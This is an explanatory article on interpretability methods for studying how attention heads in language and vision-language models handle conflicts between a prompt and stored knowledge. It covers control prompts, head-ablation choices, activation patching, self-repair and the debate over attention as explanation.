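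The three conflict types are another source of imbalance, because each comes from a different source with its own style of prompt. The vision-prior prompts require a four-step analysis of an image, the vision-text prompts include a long false description, and visual information is irrelevant or neutral in the prior-text prompts. A probe could distinguish the conflict types partly from these differences in format. That may help explain why the probe correctly identified 99.4 percent of the prior-text tokens once it had detected a conflict.

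The same imbalance affects drift, which pools all three types. Llama-3.2V's responses to prior-text prompts average 239 tokens, many of them labeled as conflict, while its responses to vision-text prompts average 1,769 tokens, few of them labeled as conflict. Based on these averages, prior-text responses account for roughly a third of the model's conflict tokens but only about 8 percent of its non-conflict tokens.

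Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of a layer's heads are active at every token of the prior-text responses and 40 percent at every token of the others, with no difference between conflict and non-conflict tokens in either group. The pooled ratios are then

$$0.34 \times 0.6 + 0.66 \times 0.4 \approx 0.47 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.08 \times 0.6 + 0.92 \times 0.4 \approx 0.42,$$

which gives a drift of 0.05 from the mixture of prompts alone.

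Heads respond to the type of text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on three heads of Llama-2-7B, where the effect of zeroing a head could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. Neither kind of text was designed to contradict the model's stored knowledge. Computing drift separately for each conflict type would remove this particular problem.

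Tokens from one response are also not independent observations. They share a prompt, and a false claim can affect every head output after it. Llama-3.2V's 2,564 responses contain over two million tokens, but the effective sample size is closer to the number of responses. Drift weights every token equally, so a long response counts for more than a short one.

### False answers in the prompt

The prior-text prompts differ from retrieval as well. Each one contains a question, the line "Is it because of the following reasons?", a list of the false answers, and an instruction for the model to answer from its own knowledge if they are wrong. A retrieved passage usually presents its content as fact and doesn't suggest that it might be wrong. The prompts also repeat the misconception in several wordings, and repetition alone can make a model more likely to follow the context, as it did with the Pythia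 models.

Tang and colleagues describe their data as a stress test and don't claim to measure how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. Their results may still apply to retrieved passages, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### The researchers' checks

Tang and colleagues address some of these concerns by raising and lowering the threshold by 20 percent, and they report that their conclusions held. This guards against the small-change case in the example above. With a threshold of 0.12 or 0.18 instead of 0.15, head 3 would be on the same side of the threshold at both tokens and the drift would disappear. However, the check can't detect a reversal of direction, and it doesn't make the two sets of tokens more alike.

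GPT-5 might have biased the labels. The researchers reply that the correct answers come from the images, the prompts and an established benchmark, and that annotators checked a sample. They also argue that similar results in three models suggest something intrinsic to such models. But all three models received the same kinds of prompt, and GPT-5 labelled all their responses, so the results could also be similar because the labels mainly separate claims from other text in every model.

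The similarity is also weaker for drift than for the probes, because drift changes sign between the two families. The depths don't match well either. The paper's summary places the peak 71 percent of the way through the 7B models and 78 percent of the way through Llama-3.2V, but layer 39 of 40 is actually 98 percent of the way through.

Drift and probe accuracy peak in similar layers, which suggests a link, but both measures use the same labels and so share their imbalances. A probe also reads the residual stream, so its accuracy at layer 20 may depend on what earlier layers added rather than on the heads in layer 20.

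### Interventions that leave the heads alone

The researchers are careful in how they describe drift. They call it a "lightweight mechanistic correlate" and a proxy for the model's engagement with a conflict. Unlike *ParamMute*, their study doesn't follow the measure with an intervention on the components it counts. It tests three other interventions:

- Visual contrastive decoding compares the model's token scores with and without the image and amplifies the difference.
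- Representation steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state at layer 20 or 39. The vector is the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of tokens, such as conflict and non-conflict tokens.
- Probe-guided control takes the five most likely next tokens and favours those after which the probe predicts no conflict.

Probe-guided control had the clearest effect, reducing the share of tokens classified as conflict from 10 to 2 percent on vision-text conflicts in R1-Onevision. The same probe guided the model and measured the result, so part of this drop may come from steering the model towards text that the probe misjudges. A language model that checked the claims in a separate test also found fewer obvious errors.

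For prior-text conflicts, probe-guided control had little effect on the share of conflict tokens, which stayed at about 15 percent in R1-Onevision and fell from 11 to 10 percent in Llama-3.2V. Steering raised the share from 15 to 20 percent in R1-Onevision.

A successful intervention on the hidden state would show that the state matters at that layer, regardless of which components produced it. Researchers would have to change the outputs of the heads that cause the drift to learn whether those heads affect the answer. Even then, such a change at a conflict token could affect only later tokens.

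Such experiments are feasible in models of this kind. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) multiplied each head's output by factors from −10 to 10 when an image and its caption disagreed. It used Qwen2.5-VL, the family from which both 7B models derive. Ortu and colleagues shifted the attention of selected heads in LLaVA-NeXT and could raise the rate of answers from stored knowledge to 74 percent or lower it to 16 percent.

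*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patched single heads in several models when an image contradicted stored knowledge. This switched 27 to 74 percent of answers from matching the image to matching stored knowledge, but at most 2.6 percent the other way. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-VL, removing groups of heads overturned up to 84.9 percent of the answers that matched stored knowledge, compared with 74.0 percent for groups of feed-forward layers. None of these experiments selected heads by how often their norms exceeded a threshold, so they don't show whether the heads that produce drift also determine the answer.

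## Testing whether a head responds to conflict itself

A passage that contradicts stored knowledge also makes the prompt longer, supplies a word to copy and contains text the model assigns low probability. A head could respond to any of these. Before attributing a change in a head's activity to conflict, researchers need a comparison prompt that removes only the contradiction.

### Four controls

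Suppose a head is more active when "The capital of France is Rome" comes before the question about France's capital. The table lists four things to compare that activity with.

| Control | Example | What it removes | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | The question alone | Activity due to the question | Any effect of added text |
| Irrelevant context | A passage about plant cells, equally long | Effects of length and of having a passage at all | A relevant passage with an answer to copy |
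| Agreeing context | "The capital of France is Paris" | Effects of relevance and copying | The word "Rome", and how unexpected it is |
| Same type of token in a supported claim | "Rome" in "The capital of Italy is Rome" | Effects of the word and its grammar | Differences in the surrounding text, and surprise |

Matching tokens across claims suits long responses, which have no second version to compare against. It is stricter than the comparison used to measure activation drift, where most non-conflict tokens come from outside any claim.

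For short prompts, researchers can combine the last two controls. Let $A(c, a)$ be a head's average activity when the prompt gives $a$ as the capital of $c$. The conflict effect is then

$$\frac{A(\text{France, Rome}) + A(\text{Italy, Paris})}{2} - \frac{A(\text{France, Paris}) + A(\text{Italy, Rome})}{2}.$$

Both halves contain the same countries and cities, so a head that is more active for "Rome" than for "Paris" scores zero. The false pairings are still less expected than the true ones, so a sentence that is unexpected but contradicts nothing, such as "The capital of France is noisy", would help separate a response to surprise from a response to conflict.

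### An effect that disappears against agreeing context

The numbers below are invented. They describe one head at the answer position, averaged over many questions about capitals. The third column gives the head's direct contribution to the score of the capital named in the text.

| Text before the question | Norm of head output | Contribution to the named capital | Apparent effect of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
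| None | 0.20 | – | 0.60 |
| Passage about plant cells | 0.35 | – | 0.45 |
| True capital | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |
| False capital | 0.80 | 0.70 | |

Adding a false capital to the question makes the head's output vector four times as long. Adding the passage about plant cells instead produces a quarter of that increase, and adding the true capital produces the same increase as the false one. This head copies the capital given in the text, whether or not it contradicts the one the model has stored.

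The head still affects the outcome, because it adds 0.70 to the score of "Rome" when the text is false. Removing it could switch the answer to "Paris", even though the head doesn't respond to conflict itself. An ablation that changes the answer therefore doesn't show that a head responds to conflict.

### Irrelevant text and the 60 percent figure

Irrelevant text may have a large effect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that models disregard their stored answer in over 60 percent of cases when any passage, relevant or not, comes before the question. In its example, a model can name the director of *The Dark Knight* when asked directly, but fails when the question follows a passage about medieval poetry.

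The study did not measure the "over 60 percent" figure itself, since each of its 9,970 queries contained either no passage or a contradicting one. It takes the figure from *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which its reference list gives under a different title. That paper sorts passages into supportive, complementary, conflicting and irrelevant ones. It reports that models suppress stored knowledge even when the passage is irrelevant, and that they still look for the answer in that passage. This supports the direction of the claim, but "over 60 percent" is best treated as a secondhand summary across six models and three domains.

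A model that disregards its stored answer may also refuse to answer instead of giving a different one. Cheng and colleagues examined 200 cases where Llama 3.1-70B could answer a question without a passage but failed when given a complementary one. In 93.5 percent of them, the model relied only on the passage and even wrote that the information was insufficient. Such refusals are a reaction to the task of answering from a document.

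*Three Regimes* attributes the displacement to two faults described in ReDeEP: copying heads that lose information from the passage, and feed-forward layers that add too much stored knowledge. But both faults would make a model rely more on its weights, and the displacement to be explained is a model relying on them less.

If irrelevant text displaces stored answers this often, comparing a contradicting passage with no passage greatly overstates the effect of contradiction. It would also overstate how strongly any heads chosen this way respond to contradiction.

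### What a head does given the token types alone

Researchers can't always find a supported claim that matches a disputed one. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer a statistical substitute. They run a model on a large body of text and average what each head adds at every occurrence of a given vocabulary entry, or token type. For type $s$ the average is

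$$\bar{o}_s = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j) \;\middle|\; \text{token } i \text{ has type } s\right].$$

A finer version predicts the head's output in a single prompt from the types of tokens in that prompt. The difference between the actual output and this prediction, $o_i - \hat{o}_i$, is the mean-field deviation. It has two parts, one from any unusual distribution of the head's attention and one from any unusual information that the attended tokens carry because of their own context.

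Subtracting a head's predicted output from its actual output could correct for differences between kinds of word. Suppose a head outputs (0.30, 0) at "Rome" in a false claim and (0.10, 0) at "the" elsewhere. With a threshold of 0.15, the head counts as active only at "Rome", the conflict token. But if the predicted outputs are (0.29, 0) and (0.09, 0), the deviation is 0.01 at both tokens, so the difference in activity came from the words rather than the conflict.

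The baseline describes average behaviour well. Applied layer by layer with no fitted parameters, it reproduced how the average vector of each token type changes in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. Early in the training of three Pythia models, Adler and colleagues could replace every head with its average without increasing the loss on real text. The models began to differ from their averages around when induction appeared.

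In trained models, prompts that required more use of the context tended to produce larger deviations. Ranking heads by deviation identified known in-context heads, but also heads that track position. A large deviation at "Rome" would therefore show that the head is doing something specific to this text, which could be ordinary copying. Adler and colleagues tested induction and learning from examples, not knowledge conflict, so the baseline would have to be combined with a context that agrees with the model's stored knowledge to isolate a response to contradiction.

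### Images that contradict common knowledge

The most direct claim that certain heads respond to conflict comes from work on images. For *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu and colleagues made the WHOOPS-AHA! dataset from WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 pictures of implausible scenes. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence and two lists of words that could complete it, one matching common knowledge and one matching the picture. For a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, the sentence is "The wolf is howling at the", the memory answer is "moon", and the context answer is "sun".

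They studied LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B. They ran each sentence without its picture and dropped cases where the model already preferred the context answer, leaving 436 examples for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma3. For the wolf sentence, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78 percent without the picture and 17 percent with it, while "sun" rose to 26 percent. Across the dataset, the memory answer remained more probable than the context answer in 27 percent of cases for LLaVA-NeXT and 24 percent for Gemma3 (another part of the paper reports 18 percent for Gemma3).

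To find the heads responsible, they converted each head's output at the answer position into token scores, as they had done with text in GPT-2. They counted how often each head scored the memory answer above the context answer, then labelled the 20 heads that did so most often memory heads and the 20 that did so least often context heads. The memory heads favoured the memory answer in 85 percent of examples, and the context heads did so in 15 percent. Most of the heads that strongly favoured one answer were in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the context heads gave 61 percent of their attention to the image, compared with 29 percent for the memory heads and 22 percent for the average head. In Gemma3, the figures were 52, 25 and 22 percent.

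The intervention rescaled attention weights at the answer position after the softmax:

$$\alpha_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1 - \lambda)\,\alpha_{\text{image}} \;\;\text{in context heads}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1 + \lambda)\,\alpha_{\text{text}} \;\;\text{in memory heads}.$$

Besides causing the shifts in LLaVA-NeXT described earlier, the intervention raised the rate of memory answers in Gemma3 from 18 to 83 percent. Applying it to 100 random heads made no substantial difference, so the effect depends on which heads it targets.

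Because $\lambda$ ranged up to 3, the intervention could reverse the context heads' attention to the image as well as remove it. A value of 1 removes this attention, while a value of 3 multiplies it by −2, so whatever these heads took from the image counts against the context answer at twice the original strength.

The success rate also compares only two words, so "moon" may score higher than "sun" even when the model is about to write something else. In LLaVA-NeXT, the memory answer's average rank among all possible next words fell from 3 to 31 at $\lambda = 3$. At higher values of $\lambda$, the model's captions degenerated into repeated fragments.

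### The evidence for recruitment under conflict

Ortu and colleagues conclude that the context heads are "selectively recruited" when stored knowledge and the image conflict, rather than used for processing image content in general. They tested this on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in an image. Setting the context heads' image attention to zero left accuracy at 0.84 in Gemma3 and 0.87 in LLaVA-NeXT. Without any image, accuracy fell to 0.50, which is chance.

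The test does show that the models can check for objects without these heads attending to the image at the answer position. But besides lacking conflict, POPE has "yes" and "no" answers, while WHOOPS-AHA! requires the model to name something in the picture. Heads that turn image content into words such as "sun" or "umbrella" would help the model name things in any picture, but might not help it answer "yes". The POPE test also used $\lambda = 1$, whereas the steering experiment went as far as reversing the heads' attention to the image.

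A closer control would keep the sentence and change the picture, so that the wolf howls at the moon. If the context heads attend to the moon as strongly as they did to the conflicting object, and raise the score of "moon" by as much, then they promote whatever they attend to, with or without a conflict. Ablating the heads wouldn't work well here, because the model could still answer "moon" from stored knowledge. Another option is a picture that supplies an answer where common knowledge has none, such as a man holding an umbrella with the sentence "The man is holding a".

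Two further results show that the heads are stable and attend to relevant places, but they don't show that the heads need a conflict. Ortu and colleagues repeated the search on Visual CounterFact, a dataset introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) that shows everyday objects in their usual colour and in a wrong one. The new search found 13 of the same 20 context heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma3, and 10 of the same 20 memory heads in each model. Random selection would give an overlap of less than one head. However, both searches used conflicts to select heads, so heads that name what is in the image would also overlap.

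The context heads also located the odd object. In 20 pictures, these heads in Gemma3 gave the object a median of 4.41 times as much attention per image patch as the background, compared with 1.74 for a gradient-based method and 0.92 for random heads. In LLaVA-NeXT the ratios were 2.05, 1.88 and 1.09. Blanking the 10 to 30 percent of patches that the context heads attended to most made LLaVA-NeXT answer from memory much more often, while blanking random patches had little effect. But the odd object in each picture is also the answer to the prompt, so a head that attends to the answer would attend to that object whether or not it was odd.

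Visual CounterFact already has the images needed to separate these possibilities because it contains a red and a blue version of the same strawberry.

### Keeping the picture and changing the question

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* uses both versions to measure answers. Asked what colour a strawberry usually is, five models had these accuracies:

| Model | Usual colour in the picture | Wrong colour in the picture |
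|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 95.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 95.7% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7% | 21.7% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7% | 32.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0% | 44.6% |

Both columns include a picture, so the drop of 40 to 77 points comes from the picture's colour. This drop doesn't measure interference alone, because an ordinary picture helps the model by showing the right answer. Testing an image with no colour information would show how much of the drop comes from losing that help.

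In the experiments on heads, the researchers instead kept the wrongly coloured picture and changed the question from "What color is a strawberry usually?" to "What color is this strawberry here?" They included only examples where the model answered both questions as intended. When they patched single heads between the runs with the two questions, 2.5 to 4.8 percent of heads had a strong effect.

Zeroing these heads together switched 68 to 96 percent of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of the answers about what the picture shows. The heads are thus needed mainly for answering from memory when the picture shows a different colour.

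The picture contradicts stored knowledge in the same way under both questions, and only the instruction differs. A head that changes between the two runs could therefore be responding to "usually" and retrieving the stored colour, and it might do the same with a red strawberry, which presents no conflict. The paper's account is consistent with this. Some of the heads affect the flow of information, and others write the answer directly. When the question changes, the heads in Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT shift attention between image and text, while in PaliGemma the vectors they attend to change.

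Instructions have an equally large effect in text. *Three Regimes* gave five models the same contradicting sentence. When told to answer only from the document, all five followed the sentence every time. When told to answer from their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8 percent and DeepSeek V3 71 percent. A control prompt for conflict therefore has to keep the instruction fixed as well as the question.

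### One contradiction, with the subject named or pictured

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) keep the contradicting text and the question the same and vary how the prompt identifies the subject. For example, a sentence might place the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. The prompt then either names the tower or shows a photograph of it, and asks where it is. They include only cases where the model can identify the subject and recall the fact without the false sentence. The table gives the percentage of memory answers for some of the models and questions.

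| Model and question | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, country of a building | 2.2 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, occupation of a celebrity | 25.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, artist of a work | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, artist of a work | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B, artist of a work | 13.1 | 6.7 |

The gap was small or absent for birth years in most models, and Gemma-3-27B showed little gap overall. Where the gap appeared, pictures led to more answers from memory, whereas in the two image studies above they made models rely less on memory. These findings are compatible because the images in those two studies contradicted the stored fact, while the pictures here only identify whom or what the fact is about.

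To trace the cause, Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens to the false sentence, starting at the first layer and extending the block upwards. When the prompt named the subject, this shifted the model strongly towards the memory answer. Most of the shift disappeared when they repeated the block but restored the feed-forward outputs at the subject's tokens to their values from the normal run. The heads therefore influenced the answer mainly by changing what later feed-forward layers added, an effect that direct logit attribution at the answer position would not detect.

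The block had little effect when the prompt showed the subject in an image instead of naming it. The researchers propose that the model recognises a subject in an image too late for the false sentence to suppress the recall of stored facts. In support, they found that copying the image's vectors from late layers into the first layer made the model answer from memory less often, closer to the rate for named subjects.

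The paper interprets the heads as detecting a potential conflict. The blocking experiment doesn't establish this, because any sentence about the Eiffel Tower might reduce recall, even one that agrees with the model's stored knowledge. Using "The Eiffel Tower is in France" as a control would show whether contradiction matters. A second control could state something false about another property, such as the construction date, before a question about location. This would show whether the suppression is specific to the disputed fact. The prompt places the subject before the question, so the heads at the subject's tokens have no information about which fact the model will need.

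### Conflict without a contradicted fact

A component that responds to conflict in general should also respond when no stored fact is involved. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, used the Stroop task, in which the model has to name the ink colour of a colour word that may not match it. Each image contained two colour words. When the second word was mismatched, 12 of 13 models gave its correct ink colour a higher probability if the first word was mismatched too, a pattern also seen in people.

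Hu looked for the source in InternVL 3.5 4B using transcoders, which approximate a feed-forward layer with a large set of features. The study therefore examines feed-forward features, not heads. A group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active on a mismatched second word when the first was also mismatched. Zeroing the group raised errors on mismatched second words from 17.5 to 59.2 percent after a matched first word and from 2.5 to 20.8 percent after a mismatched one. Accuracy on matched second words hardly changed.

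The features were dense (active in many different contexts) and had no clear interpretation. Hu concludes that they probably serve general functions, although the result looks like a specific conflict mechanism. The lack of errors on matched words is also weak evidence of specificity, because a model that could no longer ignore the word would still name the ink correctly when the two match. Measuring damage only where two sources disagree can make a general component look specialised.

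Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, placed the conflict entirely within the prompt. In one task, a model sees several worked arithmetic examples that use an unknown operation, then has to apply it to a new pair of numbers. Without examples, models perform at chance, so they have no useful stored answer. Changing one example to follow a different operation lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and by as much as 58, across two tasks and four models.

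They measured each head's sensitivity by comparing its output at the same token with and without the altered example:

$$S = \frac{\lVert o_{\text{altered}} - o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}} \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Unlike a difference between norms, this measure also registers a change of direction. Multiplying it by the attention the head gives to that example produces a vulnerability score. High-scoring heads were mostly in early to middle layers. A second group, the susceptible heads, were those whose direct support for the correct operation over the wrong one fell most. They were mostly in late layers.

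Removing five to ten vulnerability heads or susceptible heads usually improved accuracy on the altered prompts. The largest relative gains were 11.1 percent for vulnerability heads and 10.3 percent for susceptible heads, but the gain stayed below 2 percent in Qwen3-4B. Removing random heads slightly reduced accuracy in every model.

The clean prompt is an agreeing context, so the design already excludes effects of length and format. The sensitivity score still has one possible explanation other than conflict, which is that a head that takes information from an example will change whenever the example changes, even from one correct sum to another. Replacing a correct sum with a different correct one would give the baseline for $S$.

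Of the 20 strongest susceptible heads in Qwen3-4B, 10 were also identified in a second task, where the model learns the meanings of invented words, compared with only 4 of the 20 vulnerability heads. The late heads may therefore help weigh conflicting evidence in more than one task. Jiao and colleagues did not test whether the same heads matter when a passage contradicts a stored fact.

### From images to text

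As with text, changing a small set of heads at the answer position can switch the model between context and memory. Images also rule out token copying, which is hard to rule out in text. The word "sun" appears nowhere in the wolf prompt, so the context heads can't be copying it from an earlier token, as an induction head copies "Rome". They must help turn part of the picture into a word.

For the same reason, the heads found with images may not be the ones that handle contradicting documents. The clear division of attention between image and text also has no equivalent when the question and the false answer are both words. None of the image studies tested the heads it found on written false statements in the same model, although every model they used can process text.

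Campregher and colleagues' experiment with true statements is the closest that work on text has come to testing individual heads with context that agrees with the model's stored knowledge. Its results are evidence against the idea that copy-suppressing heads respond only to falsehood. The heads that JuICE and PH3 select have not been tested with the balanced comparison of countries and capitals, and nobody has recomputed activation drift using only supported claims with the same types of token.

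## Why head activity alone does not establish cause

A head can respond to the conflict itself without influencing the answer. Studies of heads make four kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence. The table states each claim for a single head and the choice between "Rome" and "Paris".

| Claim | What it states | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The head's output changes when the prompt contradicts the stored answer | Prompts that differ only in the contradiction |
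| Prediction | The head's output indicates which answer the model will give | Accuracy on new conflict prompts, some ending in each answer |
| Control | Changing the head's output changes the answer | An intervention, compared with the same intervention on other heads |
| Mechanism | The model normally settles the conflict through this head | Changes within the head's normal range, and a route from the head to the answer |

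A head's activity can differ when the context contradicts stored knowledge without predicting which answer the model will give. For example, the head's output vector might be twice as long whenever the prompt contains a false capital, whichever answer the model gives. Activation drift is at most evidence of such a difference, because it compares groups of tokens and doesn't relate heads to answers.

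A head's activity can predict the model's answer without causing it, and can even suggest the wrong role for the head. For example, strong attention to "Google" from the copy-suppressing head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small should correlate with the model giving the context answer, even though the head lowers that answer's score. Other late heads may respond to an answer that earlier layers have already determined, without contributing to it.

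If changing a head alters the answer, that doesn't show the head normally determines it, because a large enough change to almost any component can alter the answer. A head can also determine the answer without responding to conflict, like the copying head in the previous section's example. And removing a head that normally determines the answer may change nothing if another head takes over its role.

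### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers argued about a similar problem in older networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied networks with one attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

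The first test compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the prediction responds to each word. In an LSTM, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.37 on movie reviews and only about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. The correlation is probably lower in the LSTM because its vector for each word also contains information about the surrounding words, so a high weight on "waste" may reflect its neighbours. A transformer's vectors also contain information about other words after the first layer.

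In the second test, the researchers shuffled each text's attention weights, then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but moving the weight to words such as "was" gave the same prediction. The main exception was a task with hospital records, where a few words clearly indicated diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction.

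Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to how they searched for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. The model reduces a 179-word review to a single number, so many weightings will give the same result, and finding an alternative doesn't make the original explanation false.

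"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes several tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. One test trains models that give every word equal weight. On two news tasks this hardly reduced accuracy, so altering the weights on those tasks is little help in judging attention. Another test trains eight models from different random starting points. For records without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between these models, so it is less surprising that different weights can produce similar predictions.

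Next, they trained a complete network $a$ to match the predictions of the original network $b$ while attending to different words. For each text they minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL the difference between the attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. Such networks exist. On movie reviews, one of them matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights, though the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

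Finally, they gave fixed weights to a simple network that processed each word separately. The table shows its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

| Source of the weights | Movie reviews | Diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Original LSTM | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.700 | 0.503 |

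The original weights were the most useful here, so they do contain information about which words matter. On a fourth task, about anaemia, the alternative weights were just as useful.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer might rarely produce their altered weights, and that gradients are not ground truth either. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that alternative weights exist, which is a problem for anyone seeking a single true explanation of a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to know which input words mattered should use input saliency methods, which are designed to measure this.

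Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to models with hundreds of heads, although the numbers don't. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied attention weights by 5 or reversed their sign after the softmax, they separated the weights from the queries and keys that normally produce them. No query can produce a negative weight. Such experiments can support the claim that changing the weights controls the model's output, but not a claim about how the model normally produces that output.

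### What replaces the removed head

The result of an ablation depends on what researchers put in the head's place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a prediction. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers would have used. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To measure a head's contribution, researchers want the effect of deletion alone.

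An invented example shows how the choice of replacement can change the ranking of two heads. Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 1.5. Head A adds 2 to the lead on every prompt, with or without a conflict. Head B adds 1 here, but in a reference set of prompts it adds 1 on half of them and subtracts 1 on the other half. The table gives the lead of "Rome" after each ablation.

| Replacement | Head A replaced | Head B replaced |
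|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over the reference set | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Output from a random reference prompt | 1.5 | 1.5 or −0.5, equally often |

Zeroing makes A look decisive, because only removing A switches the answer to "Paris". Replacing each head's output with its average ranks B above A but doesn't switch any answers. Resampling (last row) switches half the answers for B and none for A. All three results are correct, but they measure different effects. The model depends on A's constant contribution, but that contribution contains no information about the prompt.

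The result of replacing a head's output with its average also depends on the reference set, meaning the prompts used to compute that average. If these are all conflict prompts, the average includes the head's typical response to conflict, so the replacement leaves that response in place. Averaging over prompts whose context agrees with the stored answer would remove it.

Li and Janson's own method replaces the head with the constant that does the least damage. With $M(x)$ for the model's normal prediction on prompt $x$ and $\mathcal{L}$ for the difference between two predictions, it is

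$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, o \leftarrow a),\; M(x)\big)\right].$$

No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt does less damage on average than the constant $a^*$. A random replacement can't do better, because its expected damage is an average over the constants it could be, and none of those does less damage on average than $a^*$.

They tested this in GPT-2 Small on the task of working out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, substituting the best constant did 33 percent as much damage as using the average, 18 percent as much as resampling and 11 percent as much as zeroing. They argue that the rest of the damage is spoofing, which would account for almost nine-tenths of the effect of zeroing a typical component.

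They also compared each method's ranking of heads and feed-forward layers with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeroing, 0.83 for both the average and resampling, and 0.91 for the best constant. Counterfactual ablation isn't ground truth, but the low correlation for zeroing is a concern because the pruning experiments on knowledge conflict set heads to zero. Comparing the selected heads with random ones rules out general damage, but the effect could still arise because the selected heads have larger constant outputs.

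Activation patching depends on similar choices. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched GPT-2 Small's heads on the same task and corrupted the prompt in two ways, either replacing a name with another or adding random noise to the name's vector. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

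| Type of head known from earlier work | Detected with another name | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the right name | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Notices a repeated name | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Steers attention away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Suppresses the copied name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

These counts use the change in the answer's probability. When Zhang and Nanda instead measured the difference between the two names' scores, they found both suppressing heads, 10.7 and 11.10, under either corruption. The same two heads also suppress false answers, so researchers who measure only probability when studying conflict could miss one of them.

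Noise also made head 0.10, in the first layer, look harmful, although earlier work shows that this head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces inputs unlike anything in training. They recommend replacing words with similar ones instead, and measuring score differences.

### Self-repair

Self-repair by later components can hide much of what a removed head contributed. Suppose a copying head adds 2 to the lead of "Rome". A later head that suppresses copied words cancels 60 percent of this, or 1.2. The model's other components together add 0.5.

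| Condition | Copying head | Suppressing head | Lead of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2 | −1.2 | 1.3 |
| Copying head removed, suppressing head free to respond | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Copying head removed, suppressing head held at its normal output | 0 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

With the copying head gone, the later head has nothing to suppress. The lead falls by only 0.8 instead of 2, and the model still answers "Rome". The share of the direct effect that self-repair has hidden is

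$$1 - \frac{\text{total effect}}{\text{direct effect}} = 1 - \frac{0.8}{2} = 0.6.$$

An ordinary ablation would suggest that the copying head doesn't decide the answer. Path patching corresponds to the last row, where the answer switches to "Paris". The ablation shows what the model would do without the head, while path patching shows how much the head contributed to this particular answer.

The suppressing heads accounted for only 39 percent of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured in the task with two names. Some of the rest may come from the final normalisation step, which scales up everything that remains if removing a head shortens the residual stream vector.

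Another possibility is a backup head that copies only when no earlier head has done so. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the problem this causes for a common standard of explanation, which holds that only removing the parts an explanation names should matter. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large one. A researcher who removes heads one at a time would therefore dismiss both, even though they are important as a pair.

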